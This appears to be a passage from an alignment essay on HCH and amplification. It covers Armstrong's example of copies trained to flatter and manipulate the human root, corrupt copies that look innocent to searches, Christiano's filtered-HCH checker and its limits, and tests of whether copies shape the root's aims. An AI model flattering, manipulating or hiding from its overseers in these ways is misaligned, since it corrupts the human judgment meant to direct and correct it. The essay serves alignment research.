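Christiano is also optimistic because he thinks misalignment comes from specific pressures. He doesn't argue that a system made of aligned parts is automatically aligned. His goal is to start with weak agents that aren't doing any harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. If nothing in the process rewards copies for steering the root, there is no particular reason to expect them to do so.

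A hostile critic replied that of course there is such a pressure, since even ordinary people who work for others pursue aims of their own. Christiano answered that he had described a goal he had not achieved, and that human employees are a poor comparison because they bring their whole evolutionary history to the job. He also listed three pressures he was still struggling with: people optimising deliberately to stay competitive, selection among ideas that spread from one copy to another, and harmful planning that occasionally arises in the human the copies imitate. The critic still held that the approach depends on engineers keeping the environment free of adversaries.

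Armstrong describes a pressure that could arise without anyone intending it. If the root asks several copies for a plan and stops as soon as it sees one it likes, training on those plans produces copies that are good at quickly finding a plan the root will accept, whether or not the plan is good.

This can happen fast. Say that one plan in ten flatters the root, that the root accepts 80% of flattering plans and 20% of honest ones, and that the next model produces the two kinds in the proportions the root accepted. Each round multiplies the odds of flattery by 80 / 20 = 4:

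| Round | Odds of a flattering plan | Share of plans that flatter |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 : 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 4 : 9 | 31% |
| 2 | 16 : 9 | 64% |
| 3 | 64 : 9 | 88% |
| 4 | 256 : 9 | 97% |

The percentages are invented. Armstrong also guesses that about four rounds would make copies extremely adept at manipulating the human. By then the human's tools for finding the problem would be corrupt as well. If the human searches for corrupt copies, the search will favour copies that look innocent, and a corrupt copy may look more innocent than an honest one.

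He admits this example could easily be patched. For instance, the root could read a fixed number of plans and have a different group decide which to use for training. But he objects that we still wouldn't know how many other pressures there are that nobody has thought of.

One of those he did think of comes from well-meaning people. The human at an early stage may not trust whoever will direct the more powerful copies later, perhaps because later overseers won't appreciate the details of the work. So she trains her copies to find the wording that will persuade those overseers, and distillation passes the skill on. The later copies would then have an aim that came from a human root, but not from the engineer directing them.

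### Using HCH to check HCH

Ideas that spread between copies are a special problem in HCH because the tree can be so large. In a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, an idea that people tend to repeat could spread whether or not it is true. Selection on that scale should be far stronger than the natural selection that produced humans, and might produce something that pursues its own goals through people who all mean well. Even a root with good aims might then receive replies shaped by those goals.

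Christiano responds to this in *Universality and consequentialism within HCH*. He defines two procedures, each of which uses the other:

1. *Filtered-HCH* answers a question as HCH would, except that its subcalls also go to filtered-HCH.
2. Before it returns an answer, it passes the full record of the work to *Filter*.
3. Filter asks filtered-HCH for the best argument that the record is problematic, and then asks whether, in light of that argument, to treat it as problematic.
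4. Filter repeats the check three times. If the majority find a problem, the caller receives a blank symbol in place of the answer.

Ordinary HCH trusts the computations in that record, while the filter treats them as untrusted input. If a pattern of ideas within the tree is trying to take over the tree, the pattern in some sense "knows" why the attempt could work. A universal checker knows whatever such a computation knows, so it should detect the attack in advance.

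The repetition is there for accidents. Suppose any computation of a given size goes bad with probability ε, independently of its input, and that a check is k times as large and goes bad with probability kε. The chance that at least two of three independent checks go bad is about

3(kε)²

With ε at one in 10,000 and k at 10, this is about 3 in a million, or roughly one thirty-third of ε. The gain disappears in the harder case, where an input reliably corrupts whoever reads it. The proposal is also hard for outsiders to assess. Shah summarised it for other researchers but declined to give an opinion because he didn't understand it well enough.

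Even a filter that caught every attack would miss the ministers' shared bias. An attacker pursues an end, so there is a plan to detect, but copies that happen to find school roofs more vivid than future floods have no plan. The filter might still catch the bias if it checked whether a record had changed what the root wanted, but more copies with the same bias would then judge whether the change was a problem.

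### Changing the root, then changing the subcalls

We can find out whether a woman follows her newspaper by giving her a different one. The same idea yields a test for trees:

- **Keep the subcalls fixed and change the root's aims.** Put the same copies under two engineers, one who cares mostly about residents today and one who cares as much about residents in thirty years.
- **Keep the root fixed and change the subcalls' judgments.** Give one engineer copies that favour 5%, then copies that favour 2%, with the same facts and the same letter from the council.

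Run the tree many times in each of the four combinations and record how often it recommends the wall. Let R be the average change in that frequency when the root changes, and S the average change when the subcalls do. Three versions of the flood tree would give these results:

| Version of the tree | When it recommends the wall | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| The root asks for net value and never hears of a rate | Whenever the copies favour 2% | 0 | 1 |
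| The root writes its preferred rate into the question | Whenever the root cares about later residents | 1 | 0 |
| A checker reports the rate, and copies that favour 5% call it "standard" | Only if the root cares about later residents *and* the copies favour 2% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The top row shows the original tree. The two engineers would have sent the council the same advice, which supports the system view and is strong evidence against the strong claim. The second row shows what the delegation view predicts. In the third row, the engineer who cares about later residents accepts 5% when she reads that it is standard, while the other engineer rejects 2% whatever she reads, so the advice depends on both the root and its copies.

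The weak claim needs one more variation, in which each engineer tells the copies what she cares about but names no rate. If the copies then use 2% for one engineer and 5% for the other, R is high even though a copy still picks the number. The root's goal has shaped the copy's choice, as the weak claim requires. If the copies use 5% for both engineers, the root's goal hasn't shaped that choice.

To see whether the root's own aim has moved, we would also have to ask each engineer, before and after she reads the replies, how much a flood in thirty years should count. Her answer might change because she learned something relevant about the town's debts, so the comparison should give her the same facts each time and vary only their order and emphasis. If she settles on a discount rate of 2% after one version and 5% after the other, the difference came from the presentation. Finally, we would show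 her the council's letter again. If she returns to what the council asked for, she still aims to serve it, even if her rate has changed. If she explains the letter away, the replies have changed more than her rate.

The test doesn't work on pure HCH, because every copy is Hugh and changing the root's aims changes the subcalls' aims too. Trees in which one model writes every part have a milder version of this problem, since a tester could change only the root's instructions, or freeze the copies while retraining the root. Amplification itself comes close to running the second half of the test, because each round keeps the human and replaces the copies. If her answers to the same questions change with each new generation of copies, and no facts have changed, that is a worrying sign that the copies are shaping what she intends.

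### Moral advice from a chatbot

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) ran something like the second half of the test on people. They gave 767 participants in the United States a dilemma in which sacrificing one life would save five. Before answering, each participant read a statement by ChatGPT that argued either for or against the sacrifice. As with the choice between 2% and 5%, participants could not have looked up a fact to check whether the advice was right.

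Participants' judgments tended to follow whichever statement they had read, even when they knew it came from a chatbot. The two groups read opposite advice about the same dilemmas, so they can't both have been learning the right answer. Yet 80% of participants said the statement hadn't influenced them. When they reported how they would have judged without it, their answers still leaned towards the advice they had read.

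This is one short experiment on a difficult kind of dilemma, and many people may have had no settled view about it. A professional engineer who cares about her town might be harder to move, and a model at the root might respond differently from a person. But each participant read only one statement from an early chatbot, while a root may read many replies from copies that lean the same way. The 80% figure is the most worrying for the delegation view, because it suggests that we can't find out where a root's aim came from just by asking the root.
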